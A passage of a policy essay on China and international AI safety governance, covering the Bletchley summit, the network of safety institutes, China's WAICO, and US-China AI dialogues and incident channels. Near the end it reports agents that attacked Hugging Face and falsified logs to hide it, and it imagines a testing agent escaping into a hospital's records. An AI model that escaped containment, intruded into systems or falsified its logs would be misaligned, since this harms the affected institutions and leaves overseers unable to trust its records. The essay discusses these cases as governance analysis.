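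Wu spoke at the opening session on 1 November, sharing the stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. He said that "all nations have the right to develop and use artificial intelligence technology", which Drexel took as a reference to American chip controls. He also called for countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology publicly available "on open source terms". Some in the West were growing wary of releasing powerful models openly, because anyone can then misuse them. Drexel pointed out that China benefits from open release. Its leading developers trailed the Americans, so Wu's position also suited China's commercial interests.

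Accounts of the second day conflict. Britain described the main meeting, which Sunak chaired, as a small group of "like-minded senior representatives", and China was neither on its list of participants nor in the group photograph. The next day China's science ministry said that Wu had attended a top-level ministerial meeting on 2 November. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* gave several possible reasons why Britain had not mentioned China. Dowden had said beforehand that some sessions were for like-minded countries and "it might not be appropriate for China to join". China had not backed the day's agreement on testing AI models. Wu was also junior to the other participants. The Chinese ministry would not say why China had not agreed to the testing plan, and referred questions about the arrangements to the British.

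The two accounts may describe different meetings. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports two agreements on 2 November. All the countries present supported the scientific survey that became the *International AI Safety Report*, and according to the summary, "digital ministers" committed to work on it. Leaders and their deputies separately agreed the testing plan with AI companies. Wu could have attended the ministers' meeting but not the leaders'. Either way, China joined the scientific report but not the testing plan.

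China missed substantive plans there. The ten countries and the EU planned to develop shared testing methods, explore staff exchanges and, where they could do so securely, share results with other countries where a model would be used. Ten companies, almost all American, were listed alongside them and agreed to let their next models be tested independently. Alibaba and Tencent had attended the Bletchley summit but were not among the ten.

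### What the declaration commits governments to

The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration agree that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misuse them or fail to keep them under control. They are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agree that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them.

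The Bletchley Declaration calls for little action. The signatories plan to identify shared risks and build their own policies, and they resolve to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, keep talking, and meet again in 2024. They "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The declaration sets no deadline for any policy and no threshold at which a model would count as too dangerous.

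The Bletchley summit reached much the same governments as Washington's July consultations. Of the twenty that the White House had consulted, eighteen signed the declaration at Bletchley, New Zealand joined later, and Mexico did not sign. The novelty was that China and the United States signed the same declaration.

Whether China's presence diluted the text is best judged against what governments agreed that same week without it.

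| Text | China's part | Main undertakings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G7 code, 30 October 2023 | Not a G7 member | Companies should test models, improve cybersecurity and use watermarks |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | Signed | Governments will study shared risks, write their own policies and meet again |
| Testing statement, 2 November 2023 | Did not join | Governments will build the capacity to test models; companies will let their next models undergo independent tests |

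The two texts without China are more practical, which fits the idea that including China diluted the declaration. But all three texts are voluntary, and the declaration is not the only one that allows for national circumstances. Under the testing statement, governments invest "depending on their circumstances" and arrange tests within their own legal frameworks. Martin found both summit texts "relatively thin on detail". The chair's summary also lists bolder ideas raised over the two days, including making voluntary promises legally binding, requiring proof of safety before release, and testing models early in training. The like-minded governments could have adopted any of these on 2 November, but put them off to later summits.

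Little in the declaration seems distinctively Chinese. It doesn't include Wu's defence of open-source models, although participants debated the subject, or assert that states have a right to AI technology. It discusses the digital divide and help for developing countries, but Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had as much reason as China to want those passages. It also refers more than once to human rights and fundamental freedoms, which Air Street Press probably would not have predicted. It never mentions democracy. That omission may have been needed to get China's signature, though Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also signed.

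There is little evidence that China's presence diluted the declaration, probably mainly because Britain described the risks in a text for all 28 countries and kept cooperation on testing for a smaller group. Since no earlier drafts are public, the comparison cannot rule out that British officials toned the declaration down in advance because they expected Chinese objections.

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said of those who had opposed inviting China and those who had said it would never agree, "Both were wrong." The second group was plainly wrong, since China did agree. The first group had predicted that China would not keep its word, and the agreed text contained too few obligations to test that.

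The Carnegie Endowment judged in October 2024 that inviting China had been politically difficult but correct. It reported that concern about catastrophic risks had grown in China's AI community since the summit and that China's leaders now repeatedly praised Bletchley. Some of that concern predated the summit. Chinese academics had signed a public statement on extinction risk earlier in 2023, and on 26 October that year Andrew Yao, one of the country's best-known computer scientists, joined other researchers in a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. The summit may have made Beijing more willing to listen to such researchers.

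### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists three later summits: the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, hosted by South Korea and Britain; the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, hosted by France and India; and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, hosted by India. The word "safety" was dropped from the title after Bletchley.

China continued to attend the summits at first. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists it among twenty participating governments, and also lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI and Tencent as participants. Eight governments that had signed at Bletchley, including Brazil and the Netherlands, are not on the list. Companies also made their own safety pledges at Seoul. But a government can attend a summit without endorsing everything agreed there, as Wu's second day at Bletchley had shown.

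At the Paris summit, France and India persuaded China to sign a joint declaration, but the United States and Britain declined to sign (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Critics in 2023 had expected the opposite. Britain had invited China to Bletchley only fifteen months earlier. Donald Trump had returned to office in January, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation" could stifle a growing industry.

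Vance objected to the effect of regulation on the industry, a concern that China's signature on the declaration did not address. If the United States were reluctant to accept international AI rules only because it feared China would stay outside them, that signature should have made the declaration easier to sign.

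## The network of AI safety institutes and the bodies China built

China could attend the summits, but it has never belonged to the group of governments whose experts test advanced models together. The group grew out of the testing plan that ten countries and the European Union backed on the second day at Bletchley. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, and several other governments followed. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the same eleven parties said they would link these institutes. The United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco that November.

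The network's ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy, which had backed the Bletchley plan, took part only through the EU. Kenya, the only newcomer, had no frontier developer, so having a leading model to test was evidently not a condition of entry. China, whose developers were the Americans' closest foreign competitors, was not a member.

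China's absence from the network has continued, whereas the White House list recorded a single round of consultation. The network's members meet, run tests together and agree on methods. While China remains outside, Chinese testers have no part in choosing those methods, and the number of them grows each year.

### What the institutes tested together

American, British and Singaporean experts led the first joint exercise, a pilot finished in time for the San Francisco meeting. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, several languages, and its tendency to invent facts when answering from a supplied text. The institutes learned more about testing than about Llama. Small differences in how two teams set up the same test could change the score, so one country could not simply rely on another's result.

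Singapore led a second exercise in 2025. Teams tested two openly released models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, with thousands of translated prompts in ten languages. The models' safeguards varied by language and were often weaker outside English. The teams also found that when another AI model graded the answers, humans still had to check its grading. Mandarin was one of the ten languages, although no Chinese institute belonged to the network.

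In mid-2025 the members moved on to testing whether AI agents would leak private information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. They again concentrated on testing methods. For example, an agent can take a dangerous step on the way to a harmless result, so testers need to check the record of its actions as well as the outcome.

The first two exercises give little support to the fear that Chinese officials would learn something valuable from safety cooperation. The institutes used models whose weights anyone could download, and they published their lessons, so Chinese participants would have gained little beyond what was already available to the public. The fear is much better founded for tests of weapons-related abilities.

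The governments that had founded the network then began to drop the word "safety". Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. China was still not a member at the start of 2026.

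The new name describes the narrower purpose of measuring what models can do. In principle, that weakens one reason for keeping China out, since methods for scoring tests have less to do with democratic values than rules for society do. But the American centre had begun to examine Chinese models for security weaknesses, which would make Chinese participation more awkward.

Some people in China want much the same work done. The World Internet Conference, a forum based in China, runs an AI safety programme led by Zeng Yi, a Beijing researcher, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) lists the institute network and its joint tests among American contributions to governance. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2026) uses public information to assess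 how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier risks. Most had set up institutions but were weaker at testing and at checking compliance. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

Zeng and colleagues first propose coordinating safety tests so that countries get comparable evidence, which the institutes had been attempting since San Francisco. The contributors come from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as the British Standards Institution and the French organisation SaferAI. They do not represent the Chinese government, and the text has a disclaimer to that effect. Still, the proposal is evidence that the network has natural partners in China.

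### Beijing's initiative, association and world organisation

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's programme of investment in infrastructure abroad. The same day, a foreign ministry spokesperson said it set out Chinese proposals on AI development, security and governance, according to Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023). The initiative calls for equal rights for all countries to develop AI and more say for developing countries. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct others' progress and supports talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI.

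The second body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, looks more like a reply to the institutes. Several leading Chinese research organisations presented it in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. It was a grouping of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, not a new government testing agency. At first it mainly represented its members jointly in dealings with foreigners.

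Premier Li Qiang made the largest proposal on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, calling for a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and presenting a thirteen-point action plan. The plan covers safety, infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development, according to Basu (2026) in *China's Pivot on Global AI*. No country had formally announced its membership of WAICO before the signing ceremony almost a year later, according to Stan (2026) in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. As late as May 2026, Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing proposed.

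That judgement was out of date two months later, when 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres attending (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and by 12 August China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, was referring to 38 signatories. The newsletter aicentral, in *China Plants The Flag*, infers from 29 simultaneous signatures after a year of public silence that there had been a good deal of private diplomacy, which seems right.

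Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations came to Shanghai for the conference that week, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Many more governments attended than joined the founding group by signing China's treaty.

WAICO has two permanent organs, a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. The most detailed criticism of their design comes from a sympathetic observer, Sytnik, in *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority"). She is a member of an expert council on Russia and BRICS, the group of emerging powers that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. She points out that each WAICO member has one vote and that WAICO's council seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds vote if that fails. The agreement confines WAICO to civilian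 AI.

Equal votes may matter less than who prepares the decisions. The headquarters will be in Shanghai, and the Chinese government keeps the treaty documents. According to Sytnik, the agreement doesn't require a fixed rotation of the chair among regions, limit how much a single donor may give, or create an independent scientific body, although WAICO intends to help coordinate technical standards. The agreement also has no binding procedure for settling disputes.

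WAICO's main purpose is to spread AI to countries that lack it. SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, describes WAICO's priorities in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The organisation is to train people, share technology, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's work. It also aims to reduce risks, but the programme includes nothing like the institutes' joint tests. Alongside the signing, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. He also offered a Chinese weather-warning system to thirty countries.

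WAICO barely exists yet, so any claim about how it behaves is a forecast. *The Indian Express* wrote in July that it was operational, but SESEC found in August that it was still settling its leadership. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *Roundup*, 2026). *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman as saying three days later that China was the first country to ratify and would keep working to get the organisation running. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November (Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*).

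### The United Nations, where both countries have a seat

In 2024 the United States and China co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the UN General Assembly, which adopted both by consensus. The American-led resolution, adopted in March, was on safe and trustworthy AI and had many other co-sponsors. The Chinese-led resolution, adopted in July, was on helping countries build their capacity to use AI. Neither restricted any developer, which must have made agreement easier.

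According to Basu, China followed its resolution with a Group of Friends on capacity-building, which it co-chairs with Zambia. Eighty countries and UN entities take part in the group, which holds seminars and other events. Basu expects Beijing to use WAICO in a similar way, first reaching agreement among friendly governments and then bringing a common position to the UN.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two permanent forums. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts to assess the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. Member states discuss policy at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in 2026. Neither forum can impose rules, so on the scale of inclusion they offer every member state consultation.

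The US position had changed by then. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology official, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against the appointment of the panel's forty members, and only Paraguay joined it. Like Vance's objection in Paris, this one did not depend on whether China took part.

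Basu notes that the diplomatic part of the Trump administration's AI plan aims to counter Chinese influence in international bodies but offers no programme of its own. At the start of 2026 the United States also left two smaller groups, the Freedom Online Coalition and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise. In his view these withdrawals gave Beijing an opening. Leaving a forum or voting alone in it is an odd way to reduce Chinese influence there, but the policy is coherent if Washington believes that market share will decide the important questions and these bodies never will.

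Figures from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, suggest that American dominance of the market is not assured either. The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reports that Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, while Google's Gemma had 418 million and Meta's Llama 227 million during 2026. Downloads are a crude measure, since one user can account for thousands, and the figures exclude the closed models that earn American companies most of their money. They still suggest that Chinese technology reaches many countries regardless of which agreements their governments sign.

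### Which countries joined which side

SESEC lists 37 WAICO members by name. Sixteen are in Asia (counting Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe: Belarus, Georgia and Serbia. None belongs to the G7 or the EU. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half the world's territory and population, though China accounts for a large part of both.

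Few of these 37 governments had been included in the earlier talks. Only China, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya had signed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit, and only Brazil and Kenya had been on the White House list of twenty. The description "left out of AI safety talks" fits Laos or Zambia at least as well as China, which attended Bletchley.

Pax Silica, the main grouping led by the United States, deals with supply chains rather than safety. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* describes it as covering critical minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. It had 25 signatories by August 2026. Several countries with ties to Washington have had to decide how to respond to WAICO, and they have made different choices.

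| Country | Ties to American-led efforts | Position on WAICO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | Consulted in July 2023 | Founding member |
| Kenya | Consulted in July 2023; institute network | Founding member |
| Kazakhstan | Pax Silica | Founding member |
| Singapore | Consulted in July 2023; institute network; Pax Silica | Considering an invitation |
| India | Consulted in July 2023; Pax Silica | Outside |
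| United Arab Emirates | Consulted in July 2023; Pax Silica | Outside |

Kenya is the most interesting case for safety because it belongs to both the institute network and WAICO. It could in principle bring the network's testing methods to WAICO, although WAICO has no technical body to receive them. SESEC calls WAICO a developing-country counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI, but Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are members of both. These governments appear to see no contradiction in taking training from China and standards from the OECD.

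China has not won over all its partners. Sytnik observes that only seven of the eleven BRICS countries have signed. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not. When BRICS leaders met in Delhi in September 2026, their declaration welcomed Shanghai's AI conference but did not mention the organisation that 29 countries had founded just before the conference. India wants to speak for developing countries itself, and it hosted its own AI summit in February 2026. Bangladesh chose to be an observer.

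### Whether exclusion produced the rival bodies

Chinese commentators were already complaining of exclusion before China had built most of its own AI safety bodies. On the eve of the Bletchley summit, Qin An, an expert on cybersecurity governance, told Global Times that like-minded countries were following the United States in excluding China and forming a "small circle". If he was right, admitting China to the international bodies would have removed much of its reason to build separate ones. Only indirect evidence can test this claim, because it concerns what China would have done if the West had acted differently.

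The dates rule out the simplest version of the argument, that China launched its initiative because it had been excluded. Xi announced the initiative thirteen months before the institute network first met, and Britain had already invited China to the Bletchley summit, which was two weeks away. The United States had tightened its chip controls the day before the announcement, but one day is too little time to write a diplomatic initiative of that length.

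Earlier exclusions could still have contributed. The White House had published its list in July, the G7 was writing a code without China, and the Global Partnership on AI had existed since 2020. The initiative's complaint about exclusive groups presumably referred to such arrangements. Basu points back to the 1990s, when China was wary of the US-brokered internet order but had to accept many of its norms. On his account, China has long wanted to change the rules because others wrote them. A plan that old can begin as a response to exclusion and continue even if no one excludes China again.

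China's behaviour after others included it is better evidence of why it built its own bodies. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, and the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution in July 2024. China signed the Paris declaration in February 2025 and proposed WAICO that July. In August 2025 the UN created a panel and a dialogue open to China, but Beijing kept recruiting members for WAICO. If exclusion were the main reason for China's institution-building, one would expect at least a pause after some of these successes, and none is visible.

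A defender of the claim can reply that these were limited forms of inclusion. Western governments let China sign declarations but kept it out of joint testing and denied it advanced chips, so nobody has tried the fuller inclusion that was supposed to work. That is fair, and we cannot tell from the record what full membership of the institute network would have done. The record does count against the more common hope that inviting China to a summit would be enough.

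The China AI Safety and Development Association could equally have been a substitute for the network or an attempt to join it. It appeared three months after the San Francisco meeting and gave foreign institutes a Chinese organisation to talk to. A substitute should supply what its founder could not get elsewhere, and the association did so. But a country that hopes to join a network of institutes also needs something resembling an institute, which makes the association a doubtful example of a rival body.

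Exclusion from the institute network does not explain WAICO, because even full membership would not have given China a way to offer other countries training, weather systems and help with buying AI. According to aicentral, a study published in June 2026 compared WAICO with fifteen AI governance bodies and found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones put development at the centre of its agenda. Beijing said it was filling this gap. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, presented WAICO that month as an answer to developing countries' calls to close the digital divide. Although official accounts of motive deserve suspicion, this one matches WAICO's programme.

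China has also founded similar bodies in neighbouring fields. SESEC groups WAICO with the World Data Organization in Beijing, and interprets WAICO as the product of years of effort to shape an alternative to existing rules. Sytnik thinks WAICO is both a response to Western clubs that increase pressure on China and a continuation of a long policy of promoting Chinese standards through technical committees, contracts and aid. These explanations are compatible, and the long-standing policy would have given Beijing a reason to act even without the Western clubs.

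Better evidence could show whether China built its own bodies because it was excluded from the institute network or would have built them anyway. The case for exclusion as a cause would be much stronger if China had formally asked to join the network, been refused, and only then begun work on a substitute. The case would be weaker if planning papers for a Chinese-led AI organisation dated from before 2023, or if China had set up a competing organisation for some technology even after having an equal part in writing the rules for it. The network could also test this by offering Chinese institutes a limited role, perhaps in the next multilingual exercise, and seeing whether Beijing sent competent people.

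On present evidence, China would probably have founded something like WAICO even if the institutes had admitted it. China's 2023 initiative included the idea of an international AI institution, WAICO's work differs from the institutes', and being included elsewhere did not slow China down. Exclusion probably had more effect on the association and on how persuasive the whole project sounds abroad, since Chinese diplomats who call WAICO open to every country can contrast it with the institutes' more restricted network.

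The governments that joined may have worried less about being excluded from talks than about losing access to technology. On 12 June 2026 the United States applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Financial Express. The Indian Express' *In China's creation of new global AI body* reports that the directive made Anthropic suspend access for everyone who was not an American national, and cites the episode as a reason developing countries worry that safety could become a pretext for denying them technology. Xi appealed to this worry in Shanghai when he spoke against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

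The directive came five weeks before the signing, too late to have started most of the negotiations, though it may have persuaded some hesitant signatories. It also did not concern who attends safety consultations. Washington could invite every WAICO member to its meetings and still frighten them by switching off a model they depend on.

A more direct test of exclusion may be coming. By August 2026, American officials had drafted a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps, according to The Next Web. Sytnik describes the draft as a warning that countries joining the competing Chinese system could lose their place in the American coalition. She expects Kazakhstan, which joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, to be the first to learn whether Washington will enforce this. Exclusion will have worked as a threat if Kazakhstan then leaves WAICO, but if it leaves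 Pax Silica instead, Washington will have strengthened the organisation it wanted to weaken.

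## Direct talks between the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

In the summer of 2026, American officials were arranging to discuss AI with China while drafting their warning to countries that had joined China's AI organisation. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a plan for the two governments to meet before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 24 September. Bilateral talks avoid the quarrels over guest lists that preceded the Bletchley summit, and neither side can outvote the other or finish a text alone.

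### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold such talks. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry.

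The two presidents met again in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' written accounts of the meeting include this. The United States had adopted this policy for its own arsenal in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. The statement did not define human control, and neither side offered the other a way to check compliance. Still, the statement is narrow and easy to understand, and neither leader would want to leave that decision to a machine anyway.

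### How the trade negotiators took over

The next AI dialogue took place more than two years after Geneva, under a different American president. Donald Trump and Xi agreed to it in Beijing in May 2026. South China Morning Post (2026) reported that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed the following week that the leaders had "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would hold a formal dialogue.

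According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after so many countries had signed up to China's new organisation in July. They also expected more American controls whatever the talks produced, and the United States imposed them within two months.

The meeting took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, as part of a round of trade negotiations between Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end of its account of the trade talks. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesman called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Diplomats had held the earlier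 Geneva meeting outside that mechanism.

Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC more about the meeting, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* ("Bessent says China and US will hold further AI safety talks in Shenzhen in two months"). He said the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue, including an emergency line for AI safety incidents. He hoped they would go on to discuss protocols for the main risks, such as runaway agents and non-state actors.

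According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the first round followed the logic of diplomacy and scientific exchange, and the second went to the trade teams because they already met often and had a stable channel. The analysis predicted that the AI talks would therefore lean towards trade questions, with export controls and the governance of models as the practical agenda.

The arrangement lets officials who meet every few weeks add a subject to the agenda without months of preparation. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American body that tests AI models, belongs to the Commerce Department rather than the Treasury, and in November Bessent was publicly playing down his differences with the Commerce Secretary over chips. A quarrel about tariffs could also end the AI talks.

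### The American and Chinese texts of September

Each government published a list of results when Xi's visit ended. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. The Chinese list, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), covers AI in the seventh of its eight points.

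| | American text | Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Line between governments | Channel for "SI incidents" | Channel for "AI incidents" |

The two passages are nearly the same apart from the name. "By November" allows slightly more freedom on timing than "in November". Both governments refer to a *next* exchange, which makes the New York meeting the first of the series, although some news outlets called the November talks the first.

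The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and Trump wrote on social media that Xi seemed to like the new term. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. According to Mint, the ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could go on discussing the phrase as the technology developed, but it continued to write "AI".

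Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, but researchers normally use it to mean a system far more capable than any human, which does not yet exist. Officials can hold a dialogue while using two names for the same subject. The wording matters more for an incident channel, because a duty to report "SI incidents" could be read as covering all AI or almost none of it. If the two governments ever write a binding text, they will need to define what it covers without relying on the label.

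After the summit, they also described the purpose of the dialogue differently. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes Guo as linking the talks to AI that benefits everyone and calling for the United Nations to have a central role in governing it. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios of the White House as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Beijing therefore presents the bilateral talks as a step towards global governance, which Washington has promised to prevent. The two could still exchange warnings, but this disagreement makes them unlikely to turn a bilateral agreement into a rule for other countries.

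Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) also noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of notice each side would have to give the other. According to Stan, the Americans had proposed an alert system before the summit for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, but the published wording does not include that threshold.

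After its eight points, the Chinese list adds that the two countries' armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". An AI agent that broke into a military network might therefore fall under two channels, one run by trade officials and one by military officers, and the published texts don't settle which would come first.

### Shenzhen, and the round due in November

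Bessent set out American expectations in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November (Reuters, in Business Standard, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026). He said the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue. The two sides expected to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgement in control of the technology. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but warned that "we should harbour no illusions" about their differences.

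Bessent was now talking about testing by developers before release. The September texts had covered only views and incidents.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account in Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to address AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Neither government announced an exchange of testing practices.

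Bessent reported the most specific result the next day. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he gives two versions of the understanding. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the other, no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The second is much weaker, because software that picks out targets or steers a drone makes military decisions all the time, and this version would allow it to do so alone once a person had ordered the operation.

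Readers cannot determine which version is right by looking up the agreement because, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included it. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covered much less, but both governments put it in writing. For now, the wider promise rests on one American official's description, although Xi's general remarks about human control are consistent with it.

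Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* also reports that Trump told Fox News both leaders want AI regulations. In Shenzhen that week, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He may have meant that each country should regulate its own companies, which would fit Kratsios's position.

The November exchange promised in September was separate from this summit, and preparations for it continued under the trade mechanism. Yonhap, the South Korean news agency, had assumed in September that the promise referred to the leaders' meeting. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue about to begin"), reported that the two sides had confirmed the exchange for 27 November and that their teams had been working out the agenda and participants, partly online.

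That date comes from one outlet. On 24 November, a caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for November and gave no result. The round is best treated as scheduled, since there is no confirmation that it took place or that it produced a definition of an incident or an exchange of testing methods.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the December summit of the G20, a group of large economies, in Miami. Reports of that plan do not mention a separate AI agreement. The United States, the host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan, so progress on AI is more likely to come from the two leaders' own meeting than from the group's declaration. Trade will also take up their time, since the current trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech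 disputes linger*.

### How an incident channel would work

Setting up a telephone line between the two governments is easier than setting up the domestic reporting it would depend on. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without one, officials in Washington could learn about an escaped AI agent from the press, no earlier than Beijing does.

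The two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Reporting every case of unauthorised access would give the receiving government time to prevent damage, but could overwhelm staff with minor break-ins. Limiting notifications to serious harm would reserve the channel for important warnings, but some would come too late.

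Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes incidents caused by accidents or unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has good reason to report an accident quickly, because silence makes the accident look like an attack, but it has no such reason to report an attack of its own. For attacks, the channel would be useful mainly when a third party is responsible, such as a criminal group using a stolen model.

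The channel also needs people to answer it, and Triolo thinks they would probably have to be dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The American testing centre could supply the expertise. The nearest Chinese counterpart is the AI Safety and Development Association, but companies might not be required to share information with it. Diplomats could pass messages between the two bodies, but this would cause delays and some meaning would be lost.

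Triolo's last condition is protecting sensitive information, and he thinks the channel's durability depends on it. A company that expects its report to reach a Chinese rival will report as little as the law allows, and a Chinese company will do the same if it expects its report to reach the American authorities. The domestic report and the foreign notice should therefore be separate documents. The company would tell its own government everything, and the government would pass on only what the other side needs to stop the harm.

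### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American developer is testing how well an AI agent finds security flaws. The agent gets out of its test environment and enters the patient-records system of a hospital in Chengdu. The hospital's staff see an intruder working faster than a person could, from rented American servers.

The developer can report an incident only after noticing it, which could take a while. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that it had linked the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. The agents had also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters' account in VOA. If the law required developers to report within, say, six hours, that period would begin only once the developer knew.

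If it finds out the same evening and tells the designated American office, the staff would notify Beijing at once under Triolo's threshold, because the agent has entered a Chinese network without permission. Under Chan's, they would first have to determine whether the hospital had suffered serious harm. They could not do that from Washington, and the hospital might have to cancel operations before the case qualified. A sensible compromise would be to give immediate notice of any entry into a hospital, power grid or similar system, and to cover entries into less critical targets in a routine report.

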